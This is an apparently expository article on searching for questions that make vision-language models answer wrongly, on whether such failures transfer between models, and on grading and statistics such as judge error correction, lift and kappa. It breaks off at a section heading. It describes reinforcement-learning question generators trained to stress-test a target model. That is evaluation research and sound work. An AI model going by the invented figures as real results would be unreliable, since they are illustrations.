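# Whether questions that make one vision-language model fail also make others fail, and when to stop searching for them

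## Probes, target models and the ways of searching for failures

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. Researchers test such models by asking them questions about photographs. Suppose a photograph shows three parked cars. "How many cars are there?" is an easy question. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version, which asks how many cars there would be if 20 more just like the one on the left joined the scene. The right answer is 23. A model that answers 3 has ignored the added condition, and a model that answers 20 has left out the cars already in the photograph.

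A probe is an image and a question about it that a tester uses to check whether a model answers correctly. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a study of why VLMs miscount, uses the word in another sense, for classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict the true count, the count the model will give, or whether its answer will be wrong. An image-question probe requires access only to the model's answer.

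Testers search for probes that produce wrong answers by trying them on a target model, whose wrong answers guide the search. They then try the resulting probes on a held-out model, which played no part in guiding the search. How much testers can learn from a held-out model depends partly on how closely it is related to the target, and knowing what a VLM consists of helps in judging that.

### How a VLM produces an answer

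*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes most current VLMs as having three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the contents of its patches. The connector (or projector), usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then receives the picture and the question as a single sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

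*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the chain as Z = g(X) and H = P(Z), where X is the image, g the encoder, Z the patch features, P the projector, and H the visual input that enters the language model with the question's tokens. Some VLMs instead mix the image into layers inside the language model.

A wrong answer to the car question could come from any step in the chain. The encoder might merge two overlapping cars, or the language model might receive good information about three cars and still fail to add 20. The answer alone does not show which happened. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* makes the same point about counting errors in general.

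The parts are also interchangeable. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) swaps one image encoder for another while keeping the rest of the VLM the same. Developers also mix parts in the models they release. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) combines an image encoder built by its own team with Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. Two VLMs with different names may therefore share parts, and a weakness that comes with them. If a question makes both fail, that is weaker evidence of a general problem than the same failure in two unrelated models.

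### Three ways to search

People can search for failures by looking at an image, typing a question, seeing the model's answer straight away, and rewording or replacing the question until the answer is wrong. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, report that crowd workers wrote the AdVQA dataset this way against a single model. Later projects used several models at once, with different rules for admitting a question. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, had annotators revise each question until at least one of several leading models got it wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, some with images, had a stricter rule. Every model in the check had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since a model can guess.

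When several models are in the loop, each is a target for the questions written against it. The WorldBench annotators changed the models they wrote against as stronger ones came out. They tested 321 of the roughly 2,000 questions on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus-Instruct, and another 542 on GPT-5.4-Thinking, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus-Instruct and Kimi-K2.5. Gemini-3.1-Pro is therefore a target for a little over a quarter of the benchmark. It is, strictly speaking, held out for the rest, although its predecessor Gemini-3-Pro was in the loop for 779 of those questions.

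In filtering, the tester runs the target model on every question in an existing pool and keeps the ones it gets wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from the annotations of two large image collections, COCO and GQA. The two questions in a pair are about the same image, differ in one detail and have opposite answers. For example, "Is there exactly one toilet in the image?" is paired with the same question about six toilets. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model, on every pair and took the more probable of "Yes" and "No" as its answer. A pair counted as a failure if the model's answer to either question differed from the stored answer.

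A model can get a question wrong by chance, so a filter can sample several answers to each question. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) draws 11 answers from a VLM and keeps the question only if between one and five are right, which leaves questions the model can answer, but not reliably. In all filtering of this kind, the target model's answers determine which questions are kept but not how they are worded. When a person writes questions while testing them on a live model, the model's answers also influence the wording.

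Another model can also write the questions. A question generator is a model that someone has trained or prompted to write questions about an image that a target will get wrong. Prompting alone gives a generator that never adapts, whatever the target answers. Training closes the loop. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and their set-up has three members. A questioner writes questions about an image. The target, whose parameters stay frozen, answers them. A verifier, itself a VLM, judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns, and leaving scaling factors aside, its reward for a question is

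R = Δ · V · (1 − C) − P

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Δ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the question differs from earlier ones, so that the questioner cannot keep earning reward by repeating one trick. P is a penalty equal to 1 − V. An invalid question therefore scores −1, a valid question that the target answers correctly scores 0, and one that it answers wrongly scores Δ. Xu and colleagues, the source of the car question, also train a generator on one target's errors.

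### Two questions, and three claims that are easy to confuse

That formula includes no model other than the target. The questioner therefore earns the same reward for a question that most VLMs would fail as for one that only the target fails because of some quirk of its training.

Any such search raises the question of whether its results hold for models that did not guide it. A second question is when the search has begun to learn one model's quirks, so that continuing only produces questions tailored to that model. The target model's wrong answers cannot settle this second question, because they accumulate whether or not the search has reached that point. Someone has to try the questions on a held-out model and see whether it also gets more of them wrong. The problem is clearest for a generator that trains for many rounds, but a person who writes questions against the same model all week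 may also learn its habits.

Claims that a result "generalizes" to other VLMs can mean quite different things. Question transfer concerns a fixed question: one model answered it wrongly, and another model answers it wrongly too. Sheng and colleagues print an example. A crowd worker, writing against the one target, asked how many cartoon drawings there were on a cat's tie. There were four. Three other models answered 1, 1 and 2. As the example shows, the wrong answers need not match for the question to transfer. (It does not show how often questions transfer, which takes a count over many of them.)

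Generator transfer occurs when a generator trained against one model writes new questions that are harder for another model than the questions it wrote before that training. It matters that the new questions are not selected for their results. Xu and colleagues had each generator in their comparison write its questions once and did not use any tested model's answers to select among them.

Question transfer and generator transfer can each occur without the other. A filtered pool can show question transfer with no generator involved. A generator could also transfer by leading two models to give more wrong answers, even if few of the questions that one model failed also made the other fail.

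The claim that a search method works when rerun from the beginning on each new model is weaker than the claim that the failures it finds transfer between models. Jain and colleagues present their framework as a way to find the weaknesses of any target VLM, and they test it with several pairings of questioner and target. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, make a similar claim for a tool called Revelio. It combines concepts such as a cyclist, rain and a nearby obstruction into simulated driving scenes, then looks for combinations on which the given target fails often. Even if both methods worked on every VLM, that would not show whether the scenes or questions found with one model also make others fail.

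### Testing a model that one could not train against

The three claims differ mainly in how much work they leave for a tester. Several of the leading VLMs are closed, so outsiders can send them inputs through an online interface but cannot see or change their parameters. Testers can still search these models for failures, because Revelio needs only a model's answers and the reward formula above needs only a verdict on them. But a search needs a great many answers. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that a list of just 30 concepts allows about a billion combinations. Revelio also has to query the model several times on each combination it tries, because it estimates how often the model fails there. It therefore works within a fixed budget of queries and does not try to cover every combination.

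An office that must check a VLM before buying it may have little money, little time and nobody who can train a generator. The developer may also replace the model before the search is finished, much as newer models overtook the WorldBench annotators.

If questions transfer, that office can take a set of probes that someone else found with an open model, along with the correct answers, and run it unchanged. If only generators transfer, the office needs new questions and someone to judge the answers, but it doesn't have to train a generator. If neither transfers and the method only works when rerun, the office has to carry out the whole search itself on the model it has the least access to.

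Transfer also affects what a good score means. If a new VLM does well on questions that an older one failed, it may be the better model. But if those questions mostly reflect the older model's quirks, almost any other VLM would do well on them, so the score gives a buyer little reason to trust the new one. A comparison on those questions would also rank the older model last just because it was the target.

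## What counts as a failure: the shared annotation rubric

An office that runs someone else's probes on a new model also relies on the answers that came with them. If a stored answer is wrong, every model that reads the picture correctly loses a mark, and in the results the question looks just like one that models generally get wrong. Anyone who counts failures across models therefore needs a rubric, a set of fixed rules that annotators use to judge whether a question is valid and an answer is correct. They must apply the same rubric in the same way to every model.

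### The judgments and their order

An annotator has to decide whether the image contains enough information to answer the question, which answers are correct, and whether the model's answer is one of them.

A probe should not count as a failure or a success if the image doesn't show the answer. For example, if a question asks the color of a car that a bus hides completely, a model may guess or decline, but neither response shows whether it can recognize colors. The unanswerable rate is the share of generated probes excluded for this reason. Even simple questions can often be unanswerable. Qi and Wang had one author answer 1,276 of their yes/no question pairs from the images alone, and in 359 pairs that author could not answer at least one of the two questions. The rate was highest for pairs about the position of one object relative to another, at 153 of 372. Jain and colleagues define a stricter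 test of validity, which also requires a question to be grammatical, stand on its own and have an unambiguous answer.

A valid question can have several correct answers. "Sofa" and "couch" name the same thing, and a rust-colored coat might pass as brown, orange or red. The rubric has to specify how much variation is acceptable, or annotators will grade the same answer differently.

Annotators should decide whether a question is answerable, and list its correct answers, before they see any model's answer, because both depend only on the image and the question. Suppose one model calls a coat brown. An annotator who reads that answer first may decide that brown is close enough, write "brown" in the key, and then mark a second model wrong for "orange". The second model's failure would then depend on which answer the annotator read first. Seeing the answers can also change whether an annotator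 considers a question answerable. If the photograph is murky, the annotator might mark an absurd answer as a failure but excuse a sensible guess by calling the question unanswerable.

### A model as judge, with people for the doubtful cases

Xu and colleagues give every answer one of three labels: −1 if the question is unanswerable, 0 if the answer is correct and 1 if it is incorrect. Their judge receives the image, the question and the target's answer together and assigns a single label. The labels also serve as scores for training the generator, so an unanswerable question scores lower than one the target answers correctly.

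Training needs far more labels than people can supply, so GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, does most of the labeling. It labels each answer five times, with a confidence score each time. The majority label stands if at least four of the five runs (80%) agree and every run in the majority has a confidence of at least 0.90; otherwise, a person decides the label.

To check this gate, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones. The two agreed in 88.12% of cases above the gate and 61.14% below it. (For comparison, people agreed with 75% of the verdicts on answers from the judge that Jain and colleagues used for their final results.) The gate clearly picks out the harder cases, but about one in eight labels above it still differs from the human label, and no person reviews the labels there. Asking the judge five times can reveal inconsistent answers, but not a misreading of the picture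 that it repeats with high confidence each time.

When Xu and colleagues measured the finished generators, human annotators judged whether each probe was answerable and whether the test model, GPT-4o, answered it correctly. The paper reports a failure rate (its "fooling rate") over the probes that passed, along with the unanswerable rate.

| Question generator | Failure rate | Unanswerable rate |
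|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1.00% | 12.84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.71% | 9.33% |
| GPT-4o | 7.59% | 4.50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after FuzzingRL | 34.47% | 7.75% |

The first row shows 0% because none of the questions was valid, so there were none that GPT-4o could fail. The 0% therefore doesn't measure GPT-4o's performance, which makes it a poor baseline for the rise "from 0% to 34.47%" that Xu and colleagues highlight. A fairer baseline is one of the generators that wrote mostly valid questions, such as the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

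The table also shows how much removing bad probes affects the results. If unanswerable questions counted as failures, Llama's rate would rise from 1% to almost 14%, while GPT-4o's would rise only to about 12%. Llama would then appear better than GPT-4o at finding failures because it wrote more unanswerable questions. The trained generator would still be far ahead, at about 40%.

### Settling the correct answer first

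*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) has the most careful design among these studies. It tests VLMs by altering inputs they already handle correctly. It starts from an image and a text with known reference answers, makes small edits to either or both, and looks for edits after which the model's answer is no longer among the references. Each such case is only a candidate failure, because a paraphrase can change what a question asks, and an edit to the picture can make a different answer right.

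A VLM judge then examines each candidate in two calls. In the first, it receives the original input, the reference answers and the edited input, but not the model's output. It classifies the edited input as keeping the original answer, changing the answer or no longer making sense. In the second, it receives the output and assesses whether it is correct. A candidate becomes a confirmed failure if the original answer still holds and the output is wrong. If the judge abstains in either call, the candidate does not count.

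The judge is Llama-4-Maverick, and none of the models under test is from the same family. It is not shown which method produced an input, so its judgments cannot favor one method.

In the main experiment, Duan and colleagues ran six fine-tuned models on three tasks: matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of images, and answering questions. Their default method produced 148,314 candidates, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of them. In 14.8% the correct answer had changed, so the model may well have been right to answer differently. Another 2.1% were invalid or led the judge to abstain. In the remaining 1.4%, all from the question-answering task, the model's answer was correct but missing from the reference list, which included only answers that at least four of ten people had given.

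The judge confirmed 77% to 87% of the candidates with an edited text, depending on the model and task, compared with 86% to 92% of those with an edited image. The rates were lowest for statements about pairs of images. Their truth often depends on a count or a word such as "all", so a paraphrase that changes it can make a true statement false. Any generator that makes questions harder by rewording them could have the same problem.

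Nine graduate students who were not authors then checked a sample. Two of them labeled each input independently and a third settled disagreements. They followed the judge's order, deciding the correct answer before they saw the model's, and they saw neither the judge's verdict nor the method. Their agreement before the third person stepped in, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 on the correct answer and 0.88 on the model's output. (Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.)

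The students agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures that the default method reported, depending on the task and the kind of failure. The samples were small, so the lowest of these figures has a 95% interval from 74.5% to 96.6%. Some of the remaining errors were changed answers that the judge had missed. Duan and colleagues suggest this may be because showing the judge the reference answers inclines it to decide that they still hold.

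Skipping these checks inflates the failure counts of some methods more than others. VLTest, for example, normally filters out edits that are likely to change the answer. A plain count of changed outputs would overstate the number of failures it finds by 23% with the filters on and by 39% with them off.

The design depends on having a reference answer. A generator that writes new questions doesn't supply one, so someone must first work out the answer from the image, but the order can stay the same. In AdVQA, for example, other annotators validated the crowd workers' questions.

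### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys taken from existing annotations can also be wrong. Qi and Wang took their stored answers from such annotations, and one of them checked 100 of their collected failures against the images. Of these, 45 were clear model errors, 37 had a wrong stored answer, and 18 were ambiguous. Wrong stored answers were most common in questions about colors (10 of 20) and about whether an object was present (9 of 20).

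One person made these judgments. The sample took 20 pairs from each of five question types, but the failures were spread very unevenly across those types, so 37% is not an estimate for the whole collection. It is still too high to justify treating every disagreement with the key as a model error.

Keeping only the failures raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked as failing, so the filter keeps that question. Most questions with a sound key drop out because the model gets them right. In a sample that Qi and Wang drew without regard to failure, their annotator disagreed with the stored answer on 16.6% of the 920 pairs whose questions the annotator could answer, compared with 37 in 100 among the failures. The effect is stronger for better models because they make fewer real errors, so wrong keys account for a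 larger share of their recorded failures.

Qi and Wang's remedy was a committee of three models: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge answered every question from the image with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", without seeing the stored answer or the target model's answer. The committee kept a pair of questions only if a majority of the judges agreed with the stored answer to both. It kept 33.1% of 45,430 failures, compared with 72.5% of pairs drawn whether or not the target model had failed on them.

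More than a third of the failures were probably real, because the committee also discarded some real errors. On the 100 pairs that a person had checked, which Qi and Wang also used to calibrate the committee, it accepted only one of the 37 wrong answers but discarded 15 of the 45 real errors. In 12 of those 15, most of the judges contradicted a stored answer that the human annotator had accepted, so the judges had apparently got the question wrong themselves.

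This is a problem for any study of transfer, because a question that fools VLMs in general will tend to fool VLM judges too, and the committee then throws it out as a labeling mistake. Losing some good questions was reasonable for Qi and Wang, who wanted clean training data. But someone measuring how often failures are shared would lose the cases they are looking for, so they should have people check the questions the judges reject.

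### How bad probes imitate transfer

An invented example shows how much wrong answers in the key can distort the results. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 probes on a target and a second model, and 100 of the probes have a wrong key, so both models "fail" all 100. (In practice, a model might occasionally match a wrong key by mistake.) On the other 900, the target fails 30% and the second model fails 10%. These failures are independent, so the second model's failure rate on the 900 is 10% whether or not the target failed.

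| Probes | Number | Target marked wrong | Second model marked wrong | Both marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sound key | 900 | 270 | 90 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 370 | 190 | 127 |

The two models' real errors are unrelated, but the 100 bad probes make them look linked. The second model appears to fail 190 of the 1,000 probes, or 19%. Among the 370 probes that the target appears to fail, the second model appears to fail 127, or 34%, so the tester might well report that the target's failures transfer. Without the bad probes, the second model fails 27 of the target's 270 real failures, or 10%, which is the same as its failure rate on all 900 remaining probes.

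Unanswerable questions have the same effect if annotators mark every answer to them as wrong. Testing more models does not help, because each one "fails" the same 100 probes and the apparent agreement only looks more convincing. A more elaborate measure of transfer has the same problem if it is based on these marks. The solution is to remove bad probes by looking at the image and the question before anyone knows which models failed.

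### When the judge is wrong

Even with a sound key, a judge will sometimes mark a right answer wrong or let a wrong one pass. If p is a model's true failure rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed rate = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Here s, the sensitivity, is the probability that the judge marks a wrong answer as wrong, and c, the specificity, is the probability that it marks a right answer as right. The first term counts the real failures that the judge catches, and the second counts the right answers that it wrongly marks as failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the same relation for accuracy instead of failure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges it, which for failure rates gives

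observed rate = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·p

If the same judge scores two models with true failure rates p₁ and p₂, their observed rates differ by (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₂), because the term 1 − c cancels. The judge's errors therefore shrink the difference by the factor s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

With s and c both at 0.88, the factor is 0.76. Two models that really fail 30% and 10% of the time would appear to fail 34.8% and 19.6% of the time, so the 20-point gap between them shrinks to about 15. A model that never failed would still show a failure rate of 12%.

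Overall agreement, such as the 88.12% in FuzzingRL, does not determine this factor. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, a judge with s and c both at 0.88 agrees with people 88% of the time. A judge that catches only 60% of the wrong answers but accepts 95% of the right ones also agrees 88% of the time, but its factor is only 0.55. A study that uses an automatic judge should therefore report the two error rates separately.

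If s and c are known, solving for p removes the bias:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labeled. The division is risky when the judge is poor, because a factor of 0.2, for instance, makes any error in the observed rate five times as large.

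The correction fixes the failure rate of one model but not necessarily the overlap between two models' failures, because a judge often makes the same mistake on a question whichever model answers it. If the judge misreads a picture, it may reject the right answer from every model that gives it, just as a wrong answer key would. A judge that is right 88% of the time could therefore reproduce the false transfer in the invented example, even with a perfect key.

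All of this also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. A judge from the same family as one of the models may share its image encoder or training data, misread the same pictures, and accept the resulting wrong answers, which lowers its sensitivity for that model. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.68 for the related model and 0.88 for an unrelated one, with c at 0.88 for both. If the related model really fails 33% of the time and the unrelated model 30%, the judge reports 30.5% and 34.8%, making the related model look better when it is actually worse.

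If the judge is related to a held-out model and shares its weaknesses, it would miss some of that model's real failures, and questions would seem to transfer to that model less than they do. If the judge is related to the target, the search would not be rewarded for finding the weaknesses they share, so it would not be steered toward them.

Fiedler found a reversal of this sort in real data, although with text questions rather than images. On the biology part of a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Their verdicts on Gemma 3's answers were close to uninformative, with a Youden's J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma 3's apparent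 deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that tied each model's estimate to human labels of its own answers correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

Favoritism does not explain that case, because a Gemma judge underrated a Gemma model, and so did the unrelated judge. The case does show that a judge's error rate can differ greatly between models, and that nobody can safely guess the direction from the family name. Choosing an unrelated judge, as Duan and colleagues did, removes one likely cause of such differences. People still have to label a sample of answers from each model separately to find out whether a difference remains.

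In FuzzingRL, GPT-4o is both the main judge during training and one of the models that Xu and colleagues test afterwards. People marked the final answers, so GPT-4o did not grade itself, but it may have influenced which questions it was tested on. When GPT-4o confidently misreads an image, it can mark the target's right answer as wrong, which rewards the generator for a question that GPT-4o itself would fail. This alone could raise GPT-4o's failure rate on the finished generator's questions, so GPT-4o is a less independent test than a model that had no part in the training.

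## How transfer is calculated

After annotators remove the bad probes, each model has a right or wrong mark on every remaining one. A tester measures question transfer by comparing two models' marks on the same questions, and generator transfer by comparing one model's marks on two sets of questions.

### Two models, one set of questions

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 valid probes on a target, model A, and a held-out model, B. (The numbers are invented.)

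| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| A right | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

B's conditional failure rate is its failure rate on the probes that A failed. B fails 120 of those 300, or 40%. A buyer who plans to run A's failures on B would want to know this rate in advance. But a weak enough model would fail 40% of almost any set of probes, so the rate alone does not show that the two models' failures are linked. To check for a link, the tester has to compare it with B's results on the other probes. B fails 80 of the 700 that A got right, or 11.4%, and 200 of all 1,000, or 20%.

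Lift is the conditional failure rate divided by the overall failure rate, here 40% / 20% = 2.0. B fails the probes that A failed twice as often as it fails probes in general. A lift of 1 would mean that A's failures are no harder for B than probes in general. Calculating lift also requires B's results on the probes that A answered correctly, and many searches discard those probes. If researchers publish only A's 300 failures, others can calculate the 40% rate but not the 20% rate needed for comparison.

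The conditional rate also depends on which model comes first. A fails 120 of B's 200 failures, or 60%, although the lift is still 2.0 (60% / 30%). On any shared set of questions, the two conditional rates stand in the same ratio as the two models' overall failure rates, so failures always seem to transfer better from the stronger model to the weaker one. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, report strongly asymmetric transfer among three text models that answer questions about meetings. Their searches found failures on 5.2% of probes for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the first and last of these were failure rates on one shared set, one conditional rate would be about three times the other however weak or strong the link. (In fact each search wrote its own questions, so the ratio need not hold exactly.)

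Lift avoids this asymmetry but has a ceiling. If B failed 60% of all probes, its lift could not exceed 1.67 even if it failed every probe that A failed. A weak model's low lift and a strong model's high lift may therefore reflect the same degree of shared failure.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa takes the right answers into account as well. It compares how often the two models get the same mark with how often they would if their failures were independent:

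kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A and B are both wrong on 120 of the 1,000 probes and both right on 620, so their observed agreement is 0.74. If their failures were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 of the probes and both right on 0.7 × 0.8, for an expected agreement of 0.62. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Here that is 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. Kappa is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical marks. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to compare image classifiers with people and called it error consistency.

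The subtraction matters because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for not using raw agreement. Two independent models that each fail 10% of questions will both pass or both fail on 82% of them, while two that each fail half will do so on only 50%.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a more concrete interpretation of kappa, in which B copies A's mark on some share of the questions and fails at random on the others. If the two models have equal failure rates, kappa equals the share that B copies. If the rates differ, kappa is that share multiplied by a correction factor. In the invented table the factor is 0.42 / 0.38, so the share is 28.6%. This is also the difference between B's failure rate on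 the questions A fails (40%) and its failure rate on those A gets right (11.4%). On the questions where it doesn't copy A, B fails 16% of the time.

Unequal failure rates also limit how high kappa can go. Even if all 200 of B's failures were among A's 300, kappa would reach only 0.74. If one model never fails, kappa is 0 however often the other fails. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. For the 1,000 probes in the invented table, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0.25 to 0.38 if the probes are independent.

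Kappa treats two different wrong answers as agreement, which Goel and colleagues consider a defect. Their alternative, CAPA, uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers, so two models score as similar only if they favor the same answers. Kappa's approach is right for measuring question transfer, which requires only that both models fail, but matching wrong answers are better evidence that the failures have a common cause.

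The rate at which two models' answers match depends heavily on which questions are counted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted regressions to 2,485 pairs of text models and found a baseline agreement rate of about 60% on questions that both models got wrong, 24% on those that at least one got wrong, and 69% on all questions. Chance explains part of the 60%. On a question with four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third of the time, and more often if one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting options by estimating, for each question, how often wrong answers from models outside the pair match each other.

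### When difficulty explains the link

Lift and kappa can both be high even if A and B share no particular weakness. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 probes are hard and 800 are easy, and the two models fail independently within each group.

| Probes | Number | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 180 | 120 | 108 |
| Easy | 800 | 120 | 80 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

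The bottom row is the same as before, with a lift of 2.0 and a kappa of 0.32. But B fails 60% of the hard probes and 10% of the easy ones, whether or not A failed them. The two models' failures are linked only because some probes are harder for both.

A buyer who only wants a demanding test for B can use A's failures without caring why they are hard. The reason matters if someone claims that the search uncovered a weakness A and B share, because hard questions from any other source might have made B fail as often.

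To separate the two explanations, the tester can compare A's failures with equally hard questions that the search did not find. Each question's difficulty score is the share of several other models, excluding A and B, that fail it. For each of A's failures, the tester picks a question with the same score from a pool chosen without using A's answers, then runs B on both sets. In the example, the matched set would contain 180 hard questions and 120 easy ones. B would fail 108 of the hard questions and 12 of the easy ones, which is again 40%, so difficulty alone would explain B's failure rate on A's failures. If B failed only 25% of the matched set, the 15-point difference would suggest that something A and B share, beyond the questions' general difficulty, contributes to their failures.

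Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found how much this adjustment can matter for text models. They took 72 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 451 models that had answered 11,994 harder ones. To each set they fitted a model from educational testing, in which

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a·θ + d)

Here θ is the AI model's ability, d is larger for easier questions, a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. They then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the differences were correlated between models. The correlations were strong when d was fixed at zero for every question. When d could vary, they shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

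The adjustment can also remove too much. When Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, almost no correlation remained, because a question that all of them failed counted as hard. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. A tester who scores questions with close relatives of A and B will therefore mistake their shared weaknesses for difficulty. Varied, unrelated models make better scorers, although no choice of scorers gives a neutral measure. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement.

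### One model, two sets of questions

Generator transfer needs a baseline generator, which is the same generator before its adversarial training. For any model m, the generator gain is

gain(m) = failure rate of m on the trained generator's questions − failure rate of m on the baseline generator's questions

The transfer ratio compares a held-out model's gain with the target's:

transfer ratio = gain(held-out model) / gain(target)

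Here is an invented example with one target and two held-out models.

| Model | Failure rate, baseline generator | Failure rate, trained generator | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12% | 36% | 24 points | – |
| Held-out C | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 0.50 |
| Held-out D | 40% | 46% | 6 points | 0.25 |

Half of the gain on the target carries over to C, and a quarter carries over to D. D fails 46% of the trained generator's questions, more than the target does, but it is a weak model that already failed 40% of ordinary questions. Someone who saw only the trained generator's column would wrongly conclude that more of the gain carries over to D than to C. The baseline column is needed to tell whether a low score on a trained generator's questions means that training made them hard, that the model is poor, or that any questions of that type would have given the same result.

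Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) show what a baseline adds in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, although they had no question generator. They asked VLMs to follow a spiral line and list the colored dots along it. On tightly wound spirals, GPT-5.4 got the full sequence right in only 20.3% of cases. That score alone could mean that it cannot name colors or cannot list eight things in order. But it scored 94.7% on loosely wound spirals with the same line length, line width and number of dots, so the closeness of the neighboring turns must account for most of the failures. Between the loose and tight spirals, Gemini3-Flash fell from 96.0% to 48.3% and Kimi-K3 from 91.3% to 8.7%. People fell only from 100.0% to 98.6%, so the tight spirals were legible.

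A baseline can also make a result look more modest. Jain and colleagues' trained questioner found 126 failures in its target, while the best untrained method, a prompted model, found 109. Training added 17 failures, an increase of 16%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a related argument about attempts to provoke harmful outputs. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models cannot help identify them if it succeeds just as often against safe ones.

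When Xu and colleagues track failure rates through training, their baseline is a version of the question generator that has learned the required format from examples but has had no adversarial training. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not write valid questions, so if it were the baseline, the measured gain would reflect learning to write valid questions as well as learning to write hard ones.

The transfer ratio can mislead when the gains in failure rate are small. If the target gains 2 points and a held-out model gains 3, the ratio is 1.5, but both gains may be noise. A held-out model that already fails 85% of the baseline questions cannot gain more than 15 points, so its ratio will be low if the target gained much more than that. Testers should report both gains alongside the ratio, because a held-out gain of 1 point and a target gain of 2 give the same ratio, 0.5, as gains of 12 and 24.

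### What has to stay the same

A gain measures the effect of training only if nothing else changed between the two sets of questions. Both sets should cover the same images, because a crowded street allows harder questions than a bowl of fruit. They should also have the same number of questions about each image and each ability, or one generator could look better just because its set has more counting questions. Decoding settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, must match for the two generators and stay fixed for the model that answers the questions. Annotators need to apply the same rubric to both sets. Nobody should use any tested model's answers to decide which questions to keep, since that would add a selection effect to the gain. Xu and colleagues adopt rules of this kind, with one question per image for each of 24 abilities.

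Even if both generators' question sets start with the same images and abilities, they can differ after annotators discard invalid questions. If the trained generator writes more unanswerable questions about murky photographs, its remaining questions will come from clearer ones. A tester can check for this by repeating the calculation with only the combinations of image and ability for which both generators wrote a valid question.

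Comparisons between models also need a common set of questions. Duan and colleagues start only from inputs that the model under test already answers correctly, so each model has its own set. Combined image and text edits caused 20% to 29% fewer failures in Qwen3-VL-32B than in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the task, but part of that gap may come from the different starting inputs rather than from the larger model being more robust.

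### Error bars when questions share an image

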